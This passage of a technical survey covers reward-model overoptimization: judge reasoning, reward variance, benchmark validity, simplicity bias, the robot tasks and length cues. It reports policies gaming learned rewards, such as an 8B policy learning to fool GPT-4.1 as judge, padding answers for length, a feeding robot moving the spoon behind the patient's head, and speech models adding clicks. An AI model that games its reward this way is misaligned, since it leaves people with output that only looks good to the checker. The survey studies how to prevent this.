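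*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. Its gold judge scored policies trained with reasoning judges higher than those trained with non-reasoning ones, provided the reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's own reasoning and reasoned at sufficient length. How a judge learns to reason may therefore matter more than whether it reasons. The reasoning judges were still exploitable, and with enough training, a policy as weak as Llama-3.1-8B learned to fool much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

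### Correct verdicts for bad reasons

A judge trained only on verdicts can get them right for reasons that have little to do with quality. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that correctly prefers a comforting reply to a clinical one, but because the comforting reply has bullet points. A policy trained against this judge could learn to add bullet points without becoming more comforting.

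Researchers compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and the larger RRM-32B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each judge. Proxy reward rose in both runs, but the policy's average score on other tasks kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. The researchers also compared the judges' reasons with reference explanations, most of them written by Gemini 3 Pro. On one benchmark, the reasons did not match the reference for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

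Training a judge to be more accurate didn't necessarily help the policy. Training an 8-billion-parameter judge on verdicts alone raised its accuracy from 82.7% to 89.2% on one benchmark, but the policy trained against it averaged 57.6 on the other tasks, slightly less than the 58.1 reached with the original judge. A judge rewarded only when both its verdict and its reasons were right had about the same accuracy, 89.8%, but the policy trained against it averaged 59.7.

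Across the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy correlated only weakly with the policy's final performance (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark). A stricter score that also requires the judge to give the right reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. However, there were only a handful of judges, and the researchers had trained some of them to give the right reasons.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained similar results in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, using reasons written by people. Training a judge on verdicts alone made its reasons less like the human ones. Rewarding both correct verdicts and human-like reasons undid this decline and improved the resulting policy's creative writing by 7%. Training on verdicts alone may help explain the reversal in the story experiment, where the reasoning judges were also trained that way. Raychev and colleagues raised this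 possibility but didn't test it.

### The spread of scores

When a reward model outputs a score, its accuracy depends only on how it ranks responses, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the proxy reward across a policy's responses to the same prompt. When it is low, good and mediocre responses earn nearly the same reward, so the policy learns slowly.

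Suppose a policy answers a prompt with a good response A half the time and a mediocre response B the other half. It almost never produces a third response, C, which is gibberish. Two reward models rank the three responses correctly and use the same range of scores, but one (the wide model) scores A well above B, while the other (the narrow model) scores A only slightly above B.

| | Wide model | Narrow model |
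|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 1 | 1 |
| Score of B | 0 | 0.9 |
| Score of C | −1 | −1 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Reward variance for this policy | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Updates until the policy gives A 90% of the time | about 66 | about 660 |

The last row assumes a policy with one adjustable parameter per response, exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.1. If p is the probability of A, each update raises the log-odds of A over B by

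2 × 0.1 × p(1 − p) × (score of A − score of B)

so a gap one tenth as large takes ten times as many updates. Best-of-n picks A under either model whenever A is in the sample.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount, whether proxy or gold, is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. In the example, the variance is 100 times lower under the narrow model, so the bound is 4.6 times higher, while the actual time is 10 times longer. *MMR1* (2025) proves a complementary result for a basic policy-gradient algorithm, in which the expected improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance.

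For policies with one parameter per response, Razin and colleagues also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that gets almost every comparison wrong can be fast. The inaccurate model only has to score one excellent response much higher than all the others. Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy can be nearly useless for another.

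To test the theory, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several reward models adjusted to a common scale. Five had learned from comparisons and correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. The researchers made another, perfectly accurate model by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. Its reward variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five, and it raised gold reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, one of the learned models worked better than the gold model.

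After one epoch, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The second correlation is negative partly because the comparison included a perfectly accurate reward model built to have low variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These results are mainly about speed. With longer training, gold reward leveled off sooner under the learned models than under the gold model, and it could then fall. More accurate models also tended to reach a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. High variance therefore helps a policy learn quickly, but the policy also picks up the reward model's errors quickly. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in proxy reward but not in gold reward, because it was inaccurate.

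### Regularizers that shrink score differences

Some regularizers bring scores closer together, which can slow learning without making the reward model any more robust. Suppose one halves every score. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight λ, the policy now maximizes

½ × reward − λ × KL

which has the same solution as maximizing reward − 2λ × KL. Halving the scores is thus equivalent to doubling the KL penalty, and the policy stays closer to its starting point. If researchers compare policies after a fixed number of updates, the regularized reward model may look more robust simply because the policy has optimized it less. Comparing gold reward at equal KL divergence, or at each run's peak, is fairer.

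Multiplying the scores easily undoes uniform shrinking, and algorithms such as GRPO do this automatically when they divide by the standard deviation within each group of responses. Uneven shrinking is harder to fix. If a regularizer turned the wide model into the narrow one, it would preserve the penalty for gibberish but lose most of the difference between good and mediocre answers. Rescaling could widen that gap again, but it would also magnify the errors. Overrating B by 0.2 doesn't change the order of A and B in the wide model, but it reverses their order in the narrow one.

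Combining several scores into one can also reduce the spread. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) scored groups of 16 responses on several classes of criteria. The combined score had a variance of 0.10, lower than that of any single class.

### Benchmarks as predictors of training results

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. They used each model in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. For each pair, they measured the increase in gold reward from optimizing the proxy as a share of the increase from optimizing the gold model directly. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results.

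The choice of test pairs also mattered. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n when the test compared middling responses with poor ones, and for PPO when it compared top responses with middling ones. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's stronger optimization, which moves the policy toward responses that the gold model ranks highly, so errors among those responses matter more.

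Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. They used 113 reward models to select the best of 16 responses on tasks such as math, coding and factual questions. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with performance on these tasks.

The results with PPO were different. The researchers trained the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 of the reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on a slightly different set of tasks. The table gives the range of scores in each group.

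| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 from the policy's model family, with matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 from the same family, made deliberately bad | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 from the same family, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

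The benchmark identified the bad reward models, but score differences among the decent ones hardly affected the PPO results. In the top row, the reward model that scored 49.8 led to a PPO result of 60.2, while the one that scored 68.7 led to 59.8. All the runs used a KL penalty, and the researchers reported the best checkpoint of each, so the table doesn't show which policies would have overoptimized later.

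The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results with best-of-16, yet PPO against them barely improved the policy. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training, so even a small mismatch between reward model and policy can make PPO much less effective. Malik and colleagues don't establish the cause. It could be reward variance, since a reward model that gives clearly different scores to one policy's responses may not do so for another's.

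*Nemotron-Cascade* reports a similar result. Reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring one didn't always produce the best. The Nvidia researchers suspect that gains above 90% on that benchmark make little difference in practice.

Benchmark scores can also predict best-of-n results poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks for reward models meant to reflect individual users' preferences. The best of them had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results.

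Malik and colleagues recommend using benchmarks to choose a reward model for best-of-n. For PPO, they advise developers to apply a top-scoring reward model's training recipe in their own setup instead of using the finished model.

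## Easy cues in preference data

If the better answers in a preference dataset also tend to be longer, a reward model that scores only length will match most of the labels. Length is then an easy cue, a simple feature that predicts preferences but isn't what people value. Neural networks tend to fit simple functions before complicated ones, which is known as simplicity bias. Some researchers think this bias helps networks generalize, but it can also lead a reward model to learn the easy cue instead of the real quality.

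### Two features that predict the same labels

Suppose that in every training pair, the better answer is both more accurate and longer. The reward model gives each feature a weight, and both weights start at zero. Length stands out clearly in the model's internal state, so the two answers differ by 1 on it. Accuracy is faint there, so they differ by only 0.1. The better answer's lead in score is

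lead = 1 × (weight on length) + 0.1 × (weight on accuracy)

Each gradient step raises the weights in proportion to these differences, so the weight on length is always ten times the weight on accuracy. Length therefore contributes 100 times as much to the lead as accuracy does, or about 99% of it. The model ranks every pair of this kind correctly, including held-out ones. But if an inaccurate answer is longer than an accurate one, the model scores the inaccurate one higher by almost the same margin, and a policy can raise its reward by padding its answers.

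Nothing in these labels counts against length. Pairs in which the more accurate answer is shorter would help, but slowly. If they make up 10% of the data, the weight on length still grows eight times as fast as the weight on accuracy at first. To rank these pairs correctly, the model needs a weight on accuracy more than ten times its weight on length. Most reward models are trained on their data only once, so training may end long before the weights reach that ratio. Ties between equally good answers of different lengths also provide information about length, and *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a way to choose the most useful ones.

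Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, analyze how the amount of data affects which feature wins. They model training as a search for the shortest description of the labels:

total length = bits to describe the model + number of labels × bits per label

A model that predicts the labels well needs fewer bits for each one. The following numbers are made up.

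| What the model uses | Bits to describe the model | Labels predicted correctly | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 | 80% | 0.72 |
| Accuracy | 5,000 | 95% | 0.29 |
| Accuracy and the habits of particular groups of labelers | 50,000 | 97% | 0.19 |

Length gives the shortest description of the preference data up to about 11,000 comparisons, and accuracy gives the shortest from there to about 490,000. With even more data, the shortest description also includes the labelers' habits, which may not carry over to other people. A bias toward simplicity therefore hurts when data are scarce, because it favors length, but helps when data are plentiful, because it keeps out complicated, unreliable cues. If the data were more varied, so that length predicted fewer of the labels, accuracy would overtake length with fewer comparisons.

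Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with misleading colors and watermarks, and the networks switched from one feature to another in the order the theory predicted. Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for real preference data, so a developer can't use the theory to determine which side of a threshold they are on.

### How strong the bias can be

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. It measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between the two classes. The simplest feature needed one piece, and in the others the classes alternated across five or seven bands.

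Researchers shuffled the values of some features across test examples to find out which features a network used. The network's accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simplest feature but did not change when they shuffled all the others, even when there were 249 others. Networks trained on images that combined a digit with a photograph of a car or truck also ignored the photograph, although one network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

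In one dataset, the simplest feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each seven-band feature could predict all of them. Even after an extensive search over training settings, the networks used only the simplest feature and reached about 95% accuracy on test data. Neither dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, nor a penalty on large weights changed the bias toward the simplest feature.

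The starting point did matter, because training did not always erase the banded features when a network's initial weights already used them. This is relevant to reward models, which start from language models that may already represent quality. Shah and colleagues' datasets are artificial, partly because it is hard to say what counts as a feature in real data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined simplicity bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

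### Three robot tasks

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when a policy optimizes a reward model that has learned the wrong feature. It uses three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

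Each task has a known true reward. The researchers trained an expert policy on each task, replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 attempts of varying quality. They paired every attempt with every other and used the true reward to label the 52,326 pairs. They trained a small network on these labels, then trained a new policy with this network as its reward. The table shows averages over three runs.

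| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's test accuracy | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Success rate, policy trained on true reward | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Learned reward of the first policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward of the second policy | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that the learned reward was higher for the worse policy in all three tasks. This rules out the explanation that reinforcement learning simply failed to find good behavior, because the policy trained on the true reward would then have scored higher under the learned reward too.

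In Feeding, the reward model learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. Let y be the spoon's position in centimeters, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward includes a term like −|y|, which is highest at the mouth, but the reward model learned something closer to y. The two are identical in front of the mouth, and nearly all the recorded attempts approached from there. Ten centimeters behind the mouth, the true term is −10 and the learned one is +10. The policy therefore got more learned reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

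The signed distance is also the simpler function, because its graph is a straight line, while the graph of the absolute distance has a bend. This fits the simplicity explanation, but Tien and colleagues attribute the error to the lopsided data. They did not test whether a network with less simplicity bias would avoid it.

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun. The reward model correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data, but it had also learned a slight correlation between high reward and fast-moving joints. Spinning moved the joints far faster than anything in the training data, so even a small weight on joint speed produced a large reward. In Itch Scratching, the model gave too much weight to two joints, and the robot flailed near the itch.

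More comparisons did not reliably help. Increasing them from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate in Feeding from 0.06 to 0.60. In Reacher, the same increase raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The results were better in Half Cheetah, a running task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With 52,326 comparisons, the learned reward correctly scored the better policy higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this result to the simplicity of the true reward, which suggests that a bias toward simple functions does little harm when what people want is also simple.

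Which feature a reward model learns can also depend on chance. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) had an agent carry a glass of water to a goal in a grid. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In attempts that go straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, so a reward model can learn to reward standing still anywhere. Over five runs with different random seeds, some reward models learned to reward reaching the goal and others learned to reward still water. In a version with lava to avoid, the average return was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. Choosing the most informative attempts to compare and ranking them all raised the average to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0, although the statistical evidence for an improvement across tasks was not strong.

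### More capacity or fewer inputs

Tien and colleagues also varied the size of the reward model, and the effect on the policy was mixed:

- In Feeding with 52,326 comparisons, performance improved steadily as the reward model grew.
- In Reacher with 52,326 comparisons, performance first rose and then fell below that of the smallest model.
- With only 780 comparisons, larger reward models tended to make performance worse.
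- In Itch Scratching, a larger reward model did not produce a policy that could scratch the itch.

They also compared two learned rewards directly with the true one, using a distance that is zero when two rewards agree. The smaller reward network had two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and the larger had three of 256. The larger network was closer to the true reward on states from the reward model's training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on states that policies visited during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

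These results don't contradict the size laws of Gao and colleagues, because these networks differ from theirs in more than size. The smaller one has roughly 10,000 parameters and the larger about 140,000, compared with 3 million for Gao and colleagues' smallest proxy. Both were trained from scratch on the comparisons, so the larger one's extra units gave it more freedom but no better features to start from.

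Simplifying the reward model by removing irrelevant inputs helped more consistently. The true reward in Reacher doesn't depend on joint angles or speeds. When the researchers removed all such inputs, performance improved dramatically, and it got worse almost in proportion to the number they left in. Removing inputs did not help in Feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward also uses, and the network computed the wrong function from it.

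In a separate set of Feeding runs, removing the reward model's information about what happened to the food cut success from 97% to 4%. The policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents. In Itch Scratching, the reward model already had all the low-level information it needed to recognize a scratch, but the policy improved sharply only when the researchers added a feature indicating whether the robot had scratched.

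Two other remedies failed in these experiments. A penalty for straying from the reward model's training data made performance worse, because the policy also exploited errors in the network that estimated the penalty. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy over 50 rounds did not solve the problem, although repeated rounds raised gold reward in Wolf and colleagues' language experiments.

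### Larger classifiers and rare groups

Researchers had already studied whether size and regularization affect how much image and text classifiers rely on easy cues. The Waterbirds dataset consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A classifier that relies on the background does well on average but badly on these exceptions, so researchers report accuracy on the group where it does worst.

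*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) compares ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss, with group-aware training, which minimizes the loss on the group where it is highest. Group-aware training requires a group label for each example. The paper uses Waterbirds and two other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and the cue is gender, because few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether sentences contradict each other, and the cue is words such as "never". The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

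| Dataset | Regularization | Ordinary training | Group-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong weight penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
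| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Strong regularization helped only when training also took the groups into account. A regularized network can't fit every example, and under ordinary training it fails on the rare exceptions because they hardly affect the average loss. On MultiNLI, a stronger weight penalty didn't help even with group-aware training.

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size of a classifier while giving rare groups extra weight. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The largest networks fitted all the training examples and had a lower average error, but their worst-group error exceeded 60%.

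Their explanation is that large networks tend toward solutions that memorize as few examples as possible. Suppose a preference dataset has 10,000 pairs. Labelers choose the longer response in 90% of them and mistakenly choose the less accurate one in 20%. A network that fits every label must memorize 1,000 exceptions if it uses length and 2,000 if it uses accuracy, so it uses length. A network too small to memorize the exceptions has to use the cue that best predicts the labels after the pairs are weighted. If the 1,000 pairs where the shorter response wins carry half the total weight, length predicts no better than chance, so the small network uses accuracy.

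In this account, size hurts only if exceptions are rare and the cue is more reliable than the real feature. If the longer response won in 60% of pairs, relying on length would require memorizing 4,000 labels, so the large network would use accuracy too. Consistent with this, discarding examples until all groups were equally common reversed the trend. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than that of the small network trained on all of it.

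Later work found that making a network larger does no harm under ordinary training and sometimes helps. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) varied the width and depth of several kinds of network without using group labels. Larger networks trained from scratch did no worse on the rarest groups, and larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI.

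### What carries over to reward models

Preference data can contain the kind of imbalance that made size harmful. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are over-represented among preferred ones. But developers usually start from a pretrained model, give every comparison the same weight and stop after one pass, so the model doesn't memorize all the labels. This setup is closer to that of Pham and colleagues, where larger pretrained networks relied less on easy cues. Size is more likely to be harmful if developers train for many passes and give extra weight to pairs where the cue points to the rejected response.

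For reward models, the regularization results are mainly a warning. The standard reward model loss is an average, like the loss in ordinary training, so a strong penalty could make a reward model stop fitting the few comparisons that distinguish quality from length. None of the classification studies optimized a policy, so they show which features a network uses but not how much damage a policy could do by exploiting them.

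Evidence from language reward models supports the prediction about size. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the same preference data. On the easy pairs in RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the smaller model scored 91.3% and the larger 90.3%. On the hard pairs, where superficial cues are less reliable, the smaller model scored 41.3% and the larger 49.8%, still no better than guessing. Giving less weight to comparisons that seemed to depend on superficial cues raised the smaller model's score on hard pairs by 8.7 points and the larger one's by 4.6. The study compared only two sizes, and the researchers did not train a policy against either model.

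### Length in direct alignment

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured reliance on length in policies that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. Such a policy defines an implicit reward:

implicit reward = constant × log(probability under trained policy / probability under starting policy)

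A larger constant keeps the policy closer to its starting point, so the KL budget is smaller. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three loss functions and seven KL budgets. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. Win rates typically rose and then fell as the budget grew, and the fall came soonest for the smallest model.

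They then calculated how well length explained the variation in the log-probability ratio on new prompts. It explained more of the variation in smaller models, especially the smallest, and under smaller KL budgets at every model size. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesize that a model with limited capacity, whether from few parameters or a tight KL budget, extrapolates more strongly from simple features.

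For parameter count, this matches the two-feature argument and the results on RM-Bench. The finding about KL budgets is harder to interpret, because reliance on length was strongest under small budgets, where overoptimization was weakest. A policy that has barely moved from its starting point may have changed little besides length, but it has also had little opportunity to overoptimize. Part of the correlation may also come from how the log ratio is calculated. It is summed over the words of a response, and each sampled word adds a positive amount on average, so longer responses tend to get higher totals.

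Rafailov and colleagues conclude that policies exploit more than length. When they added a length penalty to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate at a given KL divergence changed, but the model still overoptimized, possibly more than before. The corrected model won more often when the comparison adjusted for length, but under small KL budgets it did worse than the uncorrected one. Length is also only partly an easy cue. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites research that explains the preference for longer responses partly by how much information they contain, so a length penalty can remove information readers want.

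## Penalties on weights, hidden states and scores

A developer who can't remove easy cues from the preference data can still constrain the reward model, usually by adding a penalty to the training loss or by training in a way that has a similar effect. The penalty can apply to the network's weights, its hidden states (the internal vectors from which it computes a score) or the scores themselves.

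### Ordinary regularizers

Machine learning has a standard set of regularizers, and all of them work with reward models.

| Method | What it changes | What it keeps simple |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Adds (λ/2) × the sum of squared weights to the loss | Weights stay small, which usually makes the function smoother |
| Dropout | Switches off random parts of the network at each training step | No score depends heavily on a single unit |
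| Few passes | Ends training after one or two passes over the comparisons | Weights stay close to their starting values |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | Freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them | Few parameters change |
| Label smoothing | Treats each label as wrong with probability ε | Gaps between scores stay limited |

Low-rank fine-tuning represents the correction to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and a rank of 32, developers train about 131,000 numbers instead of 4.2 million. Weight decay then shrinks only the correction, which pulls the reward model back toward the original language model, whereas in full fine-tuning it pulls the weights toward zero and so away from what the language model learned.

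Label smoothing changes the loss for each pair to

loss = −(1 − ε) log P(chosen beats rejected) − ε log P(rejected beats chosen)

With ε = 0.1, this loss is lowest when the chosen response has a predicted 90% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. Widening the gap further raises this loss but continues to lower the ordinary loss.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example of a problem these methods can fix. Response A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have a true reward of 0. Labelers compare A with B 1,000 times, but A with C only once. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, a reward model that fully fits the labels raises C's score above A's without limit, and the policy learns to produce C. As the number of rarely compared responses grows, the chance that at least one gets such a score approaches 1.

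The next table adds regularizers to the example. The reward model has one weight per response, so each weight is also a score. The true leads are 1 and −1.

| Training | A's lead over B | C's lead over A |
|---|---|---|
| Full fit | 1.00 | unlimited |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.78 | 2.20 |
| Weight decay, λ = 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Weight decay, λ = 2 | 0.99 | −0.11 |
| One pass, learning rate 0.01 | about 0.98 | about −0.5 |

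Label smoothing limits C's score but still ranks it first, and it shrinks the well-supported difference between A and B. Weight decay and early stopping mainly affect C's score, which has little evidence behind it, so they can restore the right order if they are strong enough. At this learning rate, C would overtake A only after about 60 passes. However, both methods would also hold down the score of an excellent response that labelers saw only once.

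Zhu and colleagues' own remedy moves the labels toward the reward model's current predictions after each training pass. Comparisons that appear often still pull the predictions to the right values, while one that appears only once has little effect before its label softens. The method improved reward training in examples like this one and with neural networks.

Real reward models share weights between responses, so the toy results may not carry over. Controlled tests that vary one of these tools and then optimize a policy seem to be rare. Weight decay and dropout usually appear only as fixed training settings. For example, Yang, Ding and colleagues used 5% dropout in all the low-rank runs in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024). They trained these runs for two passes over the data because a third didn't improve the validation loss, and used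 one pass for full fine-tuning, which overfits more easily.

### Label smoothing with an optimized policy

Label smoothing has been tested more directly, with mixed results. Yang and colleagues trained reward models on 20,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model, then optimized a policy with best-of-n and PPO. With label smoothing, proxy reward rose while gold reward fell rapidly under both methods, and the results were worse than those of the other baselines. Accuracy did not predict this failure, since in a separate test with 40,000 comparisons, label smoothing raised the 7-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench score from 68.2% to 72.1%.

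The label-smoothing formula printed in the paper has the same pair in the same order in both terms, which would only multiply the ordinary loss by 0.8. This may be a misprint, but if the code followed the formula, the experiment didn't test label smoothing.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) is more favorable to label smoothing, provided developers can identify which labels are likely to be wrong. Suppressing incorrect and ambiguous preferences in its reward models made PPO without a KL penalty more stable. Smoothing only the doubtful labels avoids the main drawback in the toy example, where smoothing every label also shrank the difference that 1,000 comparisons supported.

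Regularization has also helped in speech synthesis, where people judged the results. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to speak Mandarin with a given emotion. The reward model classified emotions, and the policy learned from gradients passed directly through it. With an ordinary reward model, the policy learned to make mouth clicks and harsh consonants because they raised its reward.

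The researchers then fine-tuned the reward model with three regularizers. They smoothed the labels, mixed pairs of recordings and their labels, and trained on hidden states shifted slightly in the direction that most increased the loss. The last two penalize abrupt changes in the model's output. Twenty listeners rated speech from policies trained with the ordinary and regularized reward models on a scale of 1 to 5. Expressiveness averaged 3.65 with the ordinary model and 3.78 with the regularized one, and naturalness rose from 3.61 to 3.81. Before any reinforcement learning, a policy fine-tuned on emotional speech had scored 3.52 for expressiveness and 3.72 for naturalness, so optimizing the ordinary reward had made speech more expressive but less natural.

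The confidence intervals overlap slightly, and the listening test doesn't show how much each of the three regularizers contributed. The researchers did measure their separate effects on the reward model's accuracy. On one set of Mandarin recordings, label smoothing raised accuracy from 64.4% to 72.8%, adding mixing raised it to 82.3%, and adding the shifted hidden states lowered it to 81.7%. It is also unclear whether the ordinary reward model was trained on the same 10,000 human-labeled recordings, so better data may explain part of the improvement.

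### Keeping the language-model head

Developers usually discard a language model's final layer, the language-model head, when they turn it into a reward model. They replace it with a new reward head whose weights start out random. Training through this random head can distort the features that the language model had already learned. Yang and colleagues therefore keep both heads on top of the same hidden states and train on the combined loss

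loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text loss

text loss = −log σ(0.1 × log-probability of the chosen response)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and α is usually 0.01. For a long response, the text loss is about a tenth of the negative log-probability that language models normally minimize. If the chosen response has a log-probability of −200, the text loss is 20 and adds 0.2 to the total. The reward loss starts near 0.69, so the addition is noticeable but doesn't dominate.

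This penalty simplifies the reward model by keeping its features useful for writing text as well as for judging it, not by reducing the number of parameters or directly shrinking the scores. Yang and colleagues motivate the penalty by imagining a reward model that trains against an adversarial policy. Their derivation requires the language-model head to be the best policy for the current reward. They drop this requirement in practice, so the derivation doesn't guarantee that the method works.

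The table shows accuracy on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that differs from the training data.

| Reward model | 8,000 comparisons | 40,000 | 400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen language model, new head only | 68.8% | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary training | 65.1% | 70.3% | 73.4% |
| Label smoothing | not reported | 68.8% | 72.1% |
| Text loss | 71.9% | 78.7% | 79.8% |

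Freezing the language model is the most restrictive option. It did better than ordinary training with 8,000 comparisons but worse with 40,000 or more, as expected if simplicity helps most when data are scarce. The text loss beat both at every dataset size. Its advantage over ordinary training was smaller on held-out data similar to the training set (2.9 points with 8,000 comparisons and 1.1 with 400,000).

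The text loss also helped under optimization. Yang and colleagues used a 2-billion-parameter policy and proxies with 2 and 7 billion parameters. In best-of-n with up to 405 samples, gold reward reached 1.5 with the 7-billion-parameter proxy trained with the text loss, compared with 0.5 with the ordinary one. With the ordinary proxy, gold reward stopped rising or fell beyond about 4 nats. Under PPO, gold reward began to fall early with the ordinary proxies but kept rising with those trained with the text loss.

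The gold model belonged to the same Mistral family as the larger proxies, which could have favored them. But the smaller proxies were Gemma models, and GPT-4o, a judge from outside both families, agreed with the gold model. On 100 prompts with Gemma proxies, GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with the text loss in 68% of comparisons and the ordinary policy in 27%. With Mistral proxies, the figures were 73% and 21%.

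To imitate unreliable labelers, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. Overoptimization got worse with most of the other reward models, but with the text loss, gold reward still peaked above 1.0 and fell little afterward. The flips were random, but real labelers also make systematic errors, such as favoring confident answers. The text loss might not help with those, since it raises the probability of whatever response the labelers chose.

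Two further tests suggest why the method works. With 400,000 comparisons, replacing the chosen responses with ordinary pretraining text barely changed accuracy on HHH-Alignment (79.2%), but with 40,000 it lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 74.5%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from preserving the old features, though the chosen responses help when data are scarce. Another variant, based on a similar derivation, rewarded high scores for chosen responses and had no text loss. It reached only 70.0% with 40,000 comparisons, slightly below ordinary training, so where the penalty acts evidently matters a lot. A stronger penalty isn't always better, since α = 0 and α = 0.1 both did worse on unfamiliar data than values in between.

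### Summing the scores to zero

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace overoptimization to the length, or norm, of the hidden states. With a linear reward head, the score is

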